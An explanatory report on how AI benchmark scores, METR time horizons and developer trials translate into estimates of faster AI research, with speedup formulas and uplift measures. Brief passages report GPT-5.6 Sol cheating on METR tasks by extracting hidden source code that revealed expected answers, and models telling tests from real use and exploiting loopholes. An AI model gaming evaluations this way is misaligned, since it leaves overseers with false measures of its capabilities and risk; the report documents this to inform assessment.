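# From AI Task Scores to Estimates of Faster AI Research

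## From a benchmark score to a claim about the speed of AI research

AI companies test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking each attempt, and publish the share of tasks a model gets right. The companies, forecasters and risk assessors also want to know how much faster a company can build its next model with the current one helping. They can't work this out from a benchmark score alone. A model can pass nearly every task in a coding test while its maker's research goes twice as fast as before, a tenth faster, or no faster.

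Figures from a single company show how much depends on what one counts. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company, which makes the Claude models, merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while the median respondent in a March poll of its research teams guessed at four times as much output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarised an outside investigation of the same company: its models' capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. Eight, four and two don't contradict one another, because they measure different things. (Some also measure their thing badly. Anthropic thinks the eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and the four somewhat overstates it too.)

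### What AI research consists of

AI research here is short for AI research and development, so it includes the engineering needed to build, train and test models. Anthropic divides the work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next).

In practice the two are mixed together. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would let a model learn more from the same amount of computing power. Somebody has to write the code, find room on the company's chips for a trial on a small model, and watch the run in case it crashes. They then have to compare the result with a run on the old mix, judge whether the difference is real, and decide whether to spend far more on a larger trial. That last decision may take five minutes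 and matter more than all the earlier steps. Some of this work takes human hours, and some takes machine hours, during which the human waits or does something else.

AI systems are better at some ordinary parts of this work than at others. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimated how often its agents (models that use tools and work through a task step by step) succeed without human help. Its estimates were 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

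### What a coding test asks

SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, takes its problems from real open-source projects. The model gets a project's code and a bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI published in 2024, after professional developers removed problems with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Each benchmark produces a task score, which is the share of tasks in a fixed test set that an AI system completes without help.

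According to Anthropic, models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench to saturating it in two years. A benchmark is saturated when models score close to 100%, or as close as mistakes in the test set allow.

By the time the model receives one of these problems, somebody has already noticed the bug, written it up, and used the project's tests to define what counts as a fix. The model never has to wait three days for a training run or decide whether this bug is the one worth fixing. This doesn't make SWE-bench a bad test of bug-fixing, but a perfect score covers only one part of the work in the data-mix example. Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that evidence for this has to come from inside the companies.

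### Time horizons

A task score also stops being informative once models pass nearly every task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a measure called the time horizon that delays this problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

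METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each. The agent then gets six attempts at every task. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

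where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

People often misread this number. It measures how hard a task is, in the hours a human would need, not how long the agent keeps working. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Anthropic makes this mistake when it describes one of its models as able to "work for" at least 16 hours. The human hours are also for someone new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer, and an engineer who knows the code would often need less time. METR's tasks are also self-contained, well specified, and can be marked automatically. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people mark the work as a whole.

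The 16-hour figure is for Claude Mythos Preview. METR added an early version of the model to its public list in May 2026, and reported only "at least 16 hours" because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, as Understanding AI explains, and it was running short of tasks that were hard enough. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 were eight hours or longer, and the human completion times for 26 of those were estimates. The problem had already appeared with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

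The problem was worse by June. METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an upper bound of 11,400) if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not endorse any of these estimates.

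*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is METR's latest update. It uses a new set of tasks, some of them far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports, using figures from The Information, that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

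The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

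The bigger worry is that a time horizon measured on clean tasks may not carry over to research. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, and the models did poorly on them. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's internal numbers also support this concern. In October 2026, its agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the March figure, but these assignments are much shorter than a work week.

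Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores, so the exact multiples are probably unreliable. However, METR's own findings on messy tasks give reason to expect some gap.

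### Five quantities, in order

Several quantities lie between a test result and a statement about the pace of AI progress, and quoting one as if it were another causes a lot of confusion.

1. The *task score* is the share of test tasks completed, as above.
2. *Task speedup* is the time a person needs for a given task without AI, divided by the time needed with it. Writing instructions, checking results and cleaning up after failures all eat into it, while an agent that does an hour's work in ten minutes adds to it.
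3. *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, as if the researcher worked that many times faster (some authors say serial labour acceleration). It loses whatever part of the week AI doesn't touch, and gains from worthwhile jobs that nobody would have started without AI.
4. *Software speedup* is the rate of software progress with AI help, divided by the rate without it, where software progress means gains in AI capability from better algorithms, data and training methods with computing power held fixed. Ideas need computing power to test, so researchers who work ten times faster on the same chips make less than ten times the progress, though they may win some of it back by choosing better experiments.
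5. *Overall speedup* is the rate at which AI capabilities improve from all causes, divided by an earlier baseline rate. Larger training runs also improve capabilities, so doubling software progress alone less than doubles the total, but a company that starts buying chips faster can raise this figure with no help from AI whatever.

The numbers usually get smaller further down this list. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation of Anthropic, worked up the list from an overall speedup of about two. Cotra concluded that the software speedup had to be somewhat larger and the researcher uplift much larger, maybe ten, with a wide margin either way. So a researcher who reports working ten times faster and an assessor who reports that progress is twice as fast may be describing the same laboratory at the same time.

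The last item on the list also affects the first, since faster progress produces better agents. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. Each link can be strong or weak independently of the others, so two people can agree about the task scores and still disagree about what happens next.

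Suppose an agent passes 80% of coding tasks that would each take a skilled engineer one hour. On METR's scale, its 80% horizon is about an hour, and its 50% horizon is longer. The 80% could mean that the agent always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it has a one-in-five chance of failing any task. METR's data on an older model, GPT-5, suggest a mixture. Among tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest. The score is the same whether or not the failures are predictable, but an engineer who can tell in advance which tasks the agent will fail is in a much better position than one who has to check every result.

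### Replacement is a different claim

Some claims about AI in research are about replacement rather than speed. Replacement means an AI system does the whole job of a given kind of researcher, with no person filling the gaps. It is separate from the five items on the list because speedup and replacement don't imply each other. An agent might triple a researcher's output but still need the researcher to pick problems and catch errors. A system might also fully replace a company's most junior staff but barely speed up its research, if junior staff were never limiting the pace.

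Terms like "research intern" make it easy to confuse automating research tasks with replacing a researcher. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that this means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Hong (2026) ran a test closer to replacement in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, giving six models real work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, though the six included the two top models on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

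### When the tests run out

While a model still fails most of a hard test, a risk assessor can argue that a system unable to do a day's programming isn't about to take over AI research. Once the model passes, that argument no longer works, but passing doesn't show that the model can take over the research either. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. It also names AI speeding up AI research as one way progress could accelerate dramatically by 2030, so the question is becoming more pressing as the tests become less informative.

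METR had no usable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Companies have surveyed their own staff. Anthropic's safety policy now contains a threshold that refers directly to the pace of progress, and applying it requires an estimate of that pace. Assessors' estimates can differ even when they have access to private evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

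Readers outside the company can't easily check who was right. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

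## What a task score says about time saved

To turn a task score into time saved, one has to know what the engineer does before and after the agent's attempt. In the simplest case, the engineer writes instructions, checks what comes back, and redoes the task by hand if the result is no good. Write H for the time the task takes by hand, c for the time spent on briefing and review, and p for the agent's pass rate. The engineer always spends c, and spends H as well whenever the agent fails, so

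expected time with AI = c + (1 − p) × H

and the task speedup is H divided by that.

If briefing and review take 15 minutes for the agent that passes 80% of its one-hour coding tasks, the expected time per task is 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes, a speedup of 2.2. If they take 40 minutes, the expected time is 52 minutes and the speedup is 1.15. Delegating saves time only if briefing and review take less than p × H, which is 48 minutes here.

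| Briefing and review | 50% score | 80% score | 90% score | 100% score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 12 |
| 15 minutes | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 40 minutes | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

(Task speedup on a one-hour task.)

For this agent, cutting briefing and review from 15 minutes to 5 helps more than halving the failure rate. The last column is a ceiling, H/c, that no improvement in the agent can lift. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that this is Amdahl's law from computer engineering: the part of a job that a tool can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. (An engineer who sits and watches the agent work should add the waiting to c.)

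*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same formula to OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its attempts 90 times faster than the experts, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every attempt and redoes the tasks where the model's work wasn't preferred, the speedup falls from 90 to 1.12. For the older GPT-4o, the figure is 0.87, which is slower than using no AI.

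It is harsh to assume that an expert must redo every task where graders didn't prefer the model's work. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing attempts, they most often judged the work usable but worse than the human's. Lijo therefore varies the time needed to fix a failed attempt from zero to a full redo, and gets speedups ranging from 1.12 to 3.56 times. The upper figure would apply to a model that never made a mistake, if the expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing its work.

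The engineer could also have the agent retry failed tasks. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the expected time with unlimited retries is c/p, or about 19 minutes in the 15-minute case, for a speedup of 3.2. But if the agent always fails the same fifth of its tasks, retrying those never succeeds. An engineer who could recognise that fifth in advance would do it by hand and delegate the rest, averaging 24 minutes per task, for a speedup of 2.5.

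### Errors that slip through

So far the reviewer has caught every failure. If the reviewer catches only half, the engineer redoes one task in ten instead of one in five, so the expected time drops from 27 minutes to 21 and the speedup rises to 2.9. The missed failures make the agent look better, but a tenth of the tasks now go out with bugs.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) handles part of this by multiplying the cost of redoing failed work by the chance of detecting the failure, which depends on how hard the worker checks. To count the undetected failures as well, let s be the share of failures that the reviewer catches and D the time that somebody later spends on each one that gets through:

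expected total time = c + (1 − p) × [s × H + (1 − s) × D]

If a missed bug takes five hours to sort out, the average total is 51 minutes per task and the speedup is under 1.2. Lijo suggests reporting the value of D, the time a missed bug takes to sort out, at which the tool stops saving time. Here the agent saves 39 minutes per task and lets through one bug in every ten tasks, so it saves time overall as long as a bug takes less than 390 minutes to sort out, assuming the engineer working alone would have made no such errors.

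Review time should also fall as agents improve. Lijo assumes that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time spent looking, and derives that the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten hours to undo if missed. If each redo takes an hour, the best checking time is about 15 minutes for an agent that scores 80%, 12 minutes at 90%, and 4 minutes at 98%. Checking isn't worth the time once the error rate is below about 1%.

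That only works if the reviewer knows the error rate. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told it the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it 3%, it mostly didn't check, and 22.5% of the briefs went out wrong. This was one AI reviewer with its costs written into its instructions, so it isn't direct evidence about people. But an engineer who trusts an inflated benchmark score would make the same mistake.

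### Passing the tests and being usable

Code only has to pass the project's tests to count as a solution on SWE-bench, but the maintainers who decide what goes into an open-source project also care about documentation, style, and readability.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared the two standards. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model early that year. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and judged none of them mergeable, meaning good enough to add to the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. METR estimated that these four needed 26 minutes of fixing on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours a maintainer would take to do a typical task from scratch. This estimate is rough and covers only four attempts. But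 if every pass by the 80% agent needed 20 minutes of fixing, that would add 16 minutes to the expected 27, and the speedup would fall from 2.2 to 1.4.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March on a larger scale, this time with real maintainers. Four of them, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. To measure how strict the reviewers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests.

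If that held for the 80% agent, only 40% of its attempts would be usable without changes. An engineer who redid the rest would need 51 minutes on average, a speedup of under 1.2. An engineer who spent 20 minutes fixing each rejected pass, and redid only the outright failures, would need 35 minutes on average, a speedup of 1.7.

Half is probably too pessimistic for current models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and its main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and does not claim to have found a basic limit on the models' abilities.

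Automated tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct work because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked too little to catch incomplete fixes. The best score on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some of them. OpenAI no longer recommends using the benchmark.

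### Clean tasks and real ones

The formula also applies the pass rate from test tasks to real ones. Kwa and colleagues list several ways, besides automatic marking, in which METR's tasks differ from real ones. In METR's tasks, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, it rarely runs short of resources, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and the environment changes little unless the agent changes it.

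They rated all but the shortest tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas they reckon that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point went with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the success rate. Three extra points would take the 80% agent down to about 56%, and its speedup from 2.2 to about 1.4. (Extending the line to a research paper gives a success rate somewhere between 33% and less than zero, which is a good reason not to extend it.)

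Someone can clarify a messy task before handing it to a model, but writing clearer instructions takes time. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. In an ordinary office, an employee would have to write those details.

### Whose hour is it?

H is supposed to be the time the engineer would have needed, but METR's hours measure how long a newcomer takes. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who co-wrote the paper, explains that METR looks for people with the expertise of those who would normally do such work. But people with that expertise may still not know the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own codebase, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained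 it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

Suppose the one-hour task would take a staff engineer 12 minutes. With 15 minutes of briefing and review, the expected time with the agent is 17.4 minutes, so using it slows the engineer down. But people who know the code also review it faster. METR's maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to assess an attempt, compared with 8 for contractors. With a 3.5-minute review and no briefing time, the expected time falls to 5.9 minutes and the speedup goes back up to 2. An estimate that takes H from newcomers and c from insiders will therefore overstate the speedup, and the opposite mix will understate it.

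METR had only a few of these comparisons, nearly all on jobs that took the maintainers 20 minutes or less. The gap should be narrower for long projects. A newcomer who spends two weeks learning the code before a month's work takes about one and a half times as long as a maintainer, rather than five times as long.

### The dispute over METR's tasks

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes from problems like these that nobody can learn anything meaningful from the time-horizon results. By Witkin's count, METR's human times rest on about three people per task. METR found most of them through its employees' contacts and paid them by the hour, so they earned more by going slowly. Around a third of the tasks in the main set may have public solutions that the models saw in training. Witkin adds that no model got above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and thinks this should have been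 the headline result. *How to game the METR plot* makes the narrower complaint that most of the progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, and METR had just 14 tasks of that length.

Some of these objections are weaker than they look. Kwa and colleagues report that on tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half, so models must have passed 30% on the short messy tasks. METR also paid bonuses for speed, and it discarded failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The objection about context seems right if one reads the horizon as the hours an experienced employee would need.

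In January, Thomas Kwa, who led the project with Ben West, responded to criticism of the work in METR (2026). METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and Kwa conceded that he did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also accepted that some overestimation is hard to avoid, because companies can train their models on any kind of task that a program can grade.

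Kwa defends the trend. He argues that the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length would barely change the doubling time. Witkin disagrees because experts might finish the long tasks far faster than METR's newcomers did but could save little time on the shortest ones, in which case the true curve would be flatter. Kwa partly concedes this, saying that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longer times are only estimates. METR (2026) gave another reason for caution in March, when fixing a single modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less.

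METR has the stronger argument about the long-run trend, but an estimate of time saved depends on the level of H. An engineer can't use a doubling time to decide whether to hand a task to an AI today, and a fivefold error in H is enough to turn a speedup into a slowdown.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

On a one-hour task with 15 minutes of briefing and review, an agent that succeeds half the time still gives a speedup of 1.3, so it can be worth using when its work is quick to check. Kwa warns against concluding that people can delegate everything shorter than the 50% horizon. When mistakes are serious and hard to spot, an agent may need to succeed at least 98% of the time before the task is worth automating.

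Time horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. At 80% success they are roughly a fifth as long as at 50%, and METR can't measure them at 99%. Kwa estimates that measuring them at 99% would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty, compared with 30% in SWE-Bench Pro. By Lijo's rule, a user must check about 300 pieces of an agent's work and find no errors to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%.

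Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. The agent may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more human work to fix. In the formula, 1 − p goes down while the work per failure goes up.

### What a score can support

Scores are most useful for ranking models. METR does not object to this use, and Kwa notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the absolute figures, though a gap of 10% still isn't worth caring about. Even an accurate ranking by score may not match a ranking by usefulness. In METR's March comparison, GPT-5 passed the automated tests about as often as Claude Opus 4, but its code quality was substantially worse.

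A task score can give at most a range for time saved, and only if the time spent on briefing and review is also stated. If briefing and review take 15 minutes, the 80% agent gives a speedup of at most 4, however quickly its failures can be fixed. The speedup is 2.2 if every pass is usable and every failure means starting again, and 1.2 if half of the passes also have to be redone. If briefing and review take 40 minutes, the same three figures are 1.5, 1.15 and 0.8. Kwa writes that researchers would have to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand to narrow the range, using something like screen recordings.

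## Faster on the same tasks, faster on new tasks, or more value produced

Screen recordings can show how long an engineer spent on each task, but somebody still has to choose which tasks to count. People who get an AI tool do more of the work it makes easier and take on tasks they would never have started by hand. Because of this change, called task substitution, there is more than one correct measure of how much faster AI makes someone.

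METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three measures:

- *Uplift on old tasks* covers the tasks a person did before AI was available. It is the time those tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the tasks the person chooses once AI is available, including any they still do by hand.
- *Uplift in value* is the value of what the person produces with AI, divided by the value of what they produced without it. The person is free to choose different tasks in the two cases.

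Under some simplifying assumptions, uplift on old tasks is the smallest of the three and uplift on new tasks is the largest.

### An engineer's day

Suppose an engineer writes four documents and does four coding tasks in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. The engineer then gets the agent that passes 80% of its coding tasks. Including 15 minutes of briefing and review, a coding task now takes 27 minutes on average, while a document still takes an hour.

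The old day's work now takes 5.8 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/5.8, or 1.38. If the engineer still works eight hours, half on each kind of work, they finish the same four documents and about 8.9 coding tasks. All of that would take 12.9 hours by hand, so the uplift on new tasks is 12.9/8, or 1.61.

The uplift in value depends on how much the extra code is worth without extra documents to go with it. METR's example assumes that value is the square root of documents times coding tasks, so the engineer does best by splitting the day evenly both before and after. Value then rises from 4 to nearly 6, an uplift of 1.49.

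| Speedup on coding tasks | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 2.2 (the 80% agent) | 1.38 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 10.5 |

(METR's own examples use speedups of 2 and 5. In this set-up the three measures are the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means of 1 and the coding speedup.)

The choice of measure hardly matters for a weak tool, but if a tool makes coding 20 times faster, the same engineer is either about twice or about ten times as productive, depending on the measure.

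Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the ordering. Write H for the time a task takes by hand and A for the time it takes with AI. Write m for the amount of each task in the old mix, n for the amount in the new mix, and u for the value of the result. Adding up over all tasks,

uplift on old tasks = Σ (H × m) / Σ (A × m)

uplift in value = u(n) / u(m)

uplift on new tasks = Σ (H × n) / Σ (A × n)

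The proof relies on what the person could have done but didn't. With the agent, the engineer could have produced 1.38 times as much of everything in the old mix. They chose a different mix, so it must be worth at least 1.38 times the old day. Without the agent, they could have produced the new mix scaled down by a factor of 1.61. They didn't, so the old day must have been worth at least that scaled-down version, and the gain in value can't exceed 1.61. (Economists use the same argument to put bounds on the cost of living when shoppers switch to whatever has become cheaper.)

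This requires that doing 1.38 times as much of every task produces 1.38 times the value. It also requires people to know how much AI speeds up each task and to spend their time accordingly. METR points out that people act on the speedup they believe they get, and may use a tool today to get better at it for next year. If such effects are large enough, the ordering can reverse.

### Tools that nobody would have built by hand

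Time saved and value differ most for work that people do only because AI made it quick. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, and AI doesn't speed up their ordinary work. One week they spend 38 hours on ordinary work and 2 hours getting an agent to build a dashboard for looking through results. Building it by hand would have taken 60 hours, but the dashboard is worth about as much to the project as four hours of ordinary work.

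The uplift on new tasks is (38 + 60)/40, or 2.45. The uplift on old tasks is 1, and the uplift in value is (38 + 4)/40, or 1.05. The dashboard was worth two hours of the researcher's time, but not 60. If building it by hand would have taken 600 hours, the uplift on new tasks would be about 16 and the uplift in value would still be 1.05.

METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Months of work now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain in productivity. But earlier tools had already made such apps much easier to build, and he still hadn't built any, so they can't have been worth much to him. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks are common and partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while economic statistics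 show only modest growth.

An estimate can also mix the measures without anyone noticing. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by around 17%. This is roughly 0.11 × ln 5, because they found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for a task by 80%, a fivefold speedup. The 11% comes from a standard list of what each occupation does, so it describes old tasks. The fivefold speedup comes from requests that people chose to send to Claude. A translator may get a fivefold speedup on the paragraphs they paste into a chatbot, and much less on the rest of their translating. METR therefore thinks 17% is probably too high, even though an estimate based on old tasks would normally be too low.

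### The trial that found a slowdown

The most direct way to measure uplift is to fix a list of tasks and then randomly choose which ones people may use AI for. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this at METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real issues, such as bugs to fix and features to add, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

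Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a task speedup of 0.84. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output, or with no visible activity. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also slowed down more on issues they knew well, which fits the earlier point that AI can't easily speed up people who already know the work well.

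These results come from tools that are now out of date. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that more reliable systems might speed up the same developers on the same projects, and that small new projects or unfamiliar code might already have shown a gain. The finding about beliefs will probably last longer, because it concerns people's ability to judge their own speed. METR's ordering of the three measures assumes that people know where AI helps them, and this finding casts doubt on that assumption.

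This trial comes closest to measuring uplift on old tasks. The developers fixed their task lists before the coin flip, so AI couldn't inflate the result by producing longer code or by splitting one job into several. Studies that count lines of code or code changes, which had found gains of 14% to 51%, can be inflated in both ways. The match isn't exact, since the developers wrote their lists in 2025, when they already had AI tools. But METR saw little sign that they had changed what they worked on, so AI's effects on speed and value were probably similar in this group.

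### Developers who wouldn't go back

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These reductions correspond to speedups of 1.22 and 1.04 times.

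METR doesn't trust either number. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another said working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too.

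Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the speedup from AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. The speedup on all eleven is 40/22, or 1.8. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the trial will show no speedup. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. It also thinks developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster.

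The time measurements had also become unreliable. Developers would start an agent on one task and work on something unrelated until it finished, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken them. A trial that times one issue at a time captures little of the benefit of running several agents at once, and much of the gain may come from doing that.

METR responded by reworking its methods. It considered running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It also considered having each developer work entirely with or entirely without AI, so that nobody could choose tasks to suit the coin flip, though even fewer people might then agree to take part. A third option was to give everyone the same task.

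METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) is a pilot of that last design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

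Nobody had to work without AI, which solves the recruitment problem, and nobody could switch to a more convenient task. But the 1.8 figure compares two models. Finding the uplift over working by hand would require multiplying it by Opus 4.6's own uplift on the same task, which the pilot doesn't provide. The task, making a script run faster, is real AI research, but it has an unusually clear measure of success and is the sort of work agents do best.

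### Estimating the time from transcripts

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff's everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. For the time spent with AI, METR counted every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message, counting each window once however many agents were running. For the time without AI, METR had GPT-5 read a compressed version of each transcript and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output. METR told GPT-5 to exclude failed work and time spent setting up agents.

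The ratio of the two ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest average, 11.6, kept more than two main agents running at once and sometimes left them alone for hours. The other six averaged between 2.1 and 6.3 and rarely ran more than one at a time. METR can't say whether running more agents caused the higher ratio, or whether the additional work was worth much.

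This is uplift only on the new tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code. METR calls it a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity.

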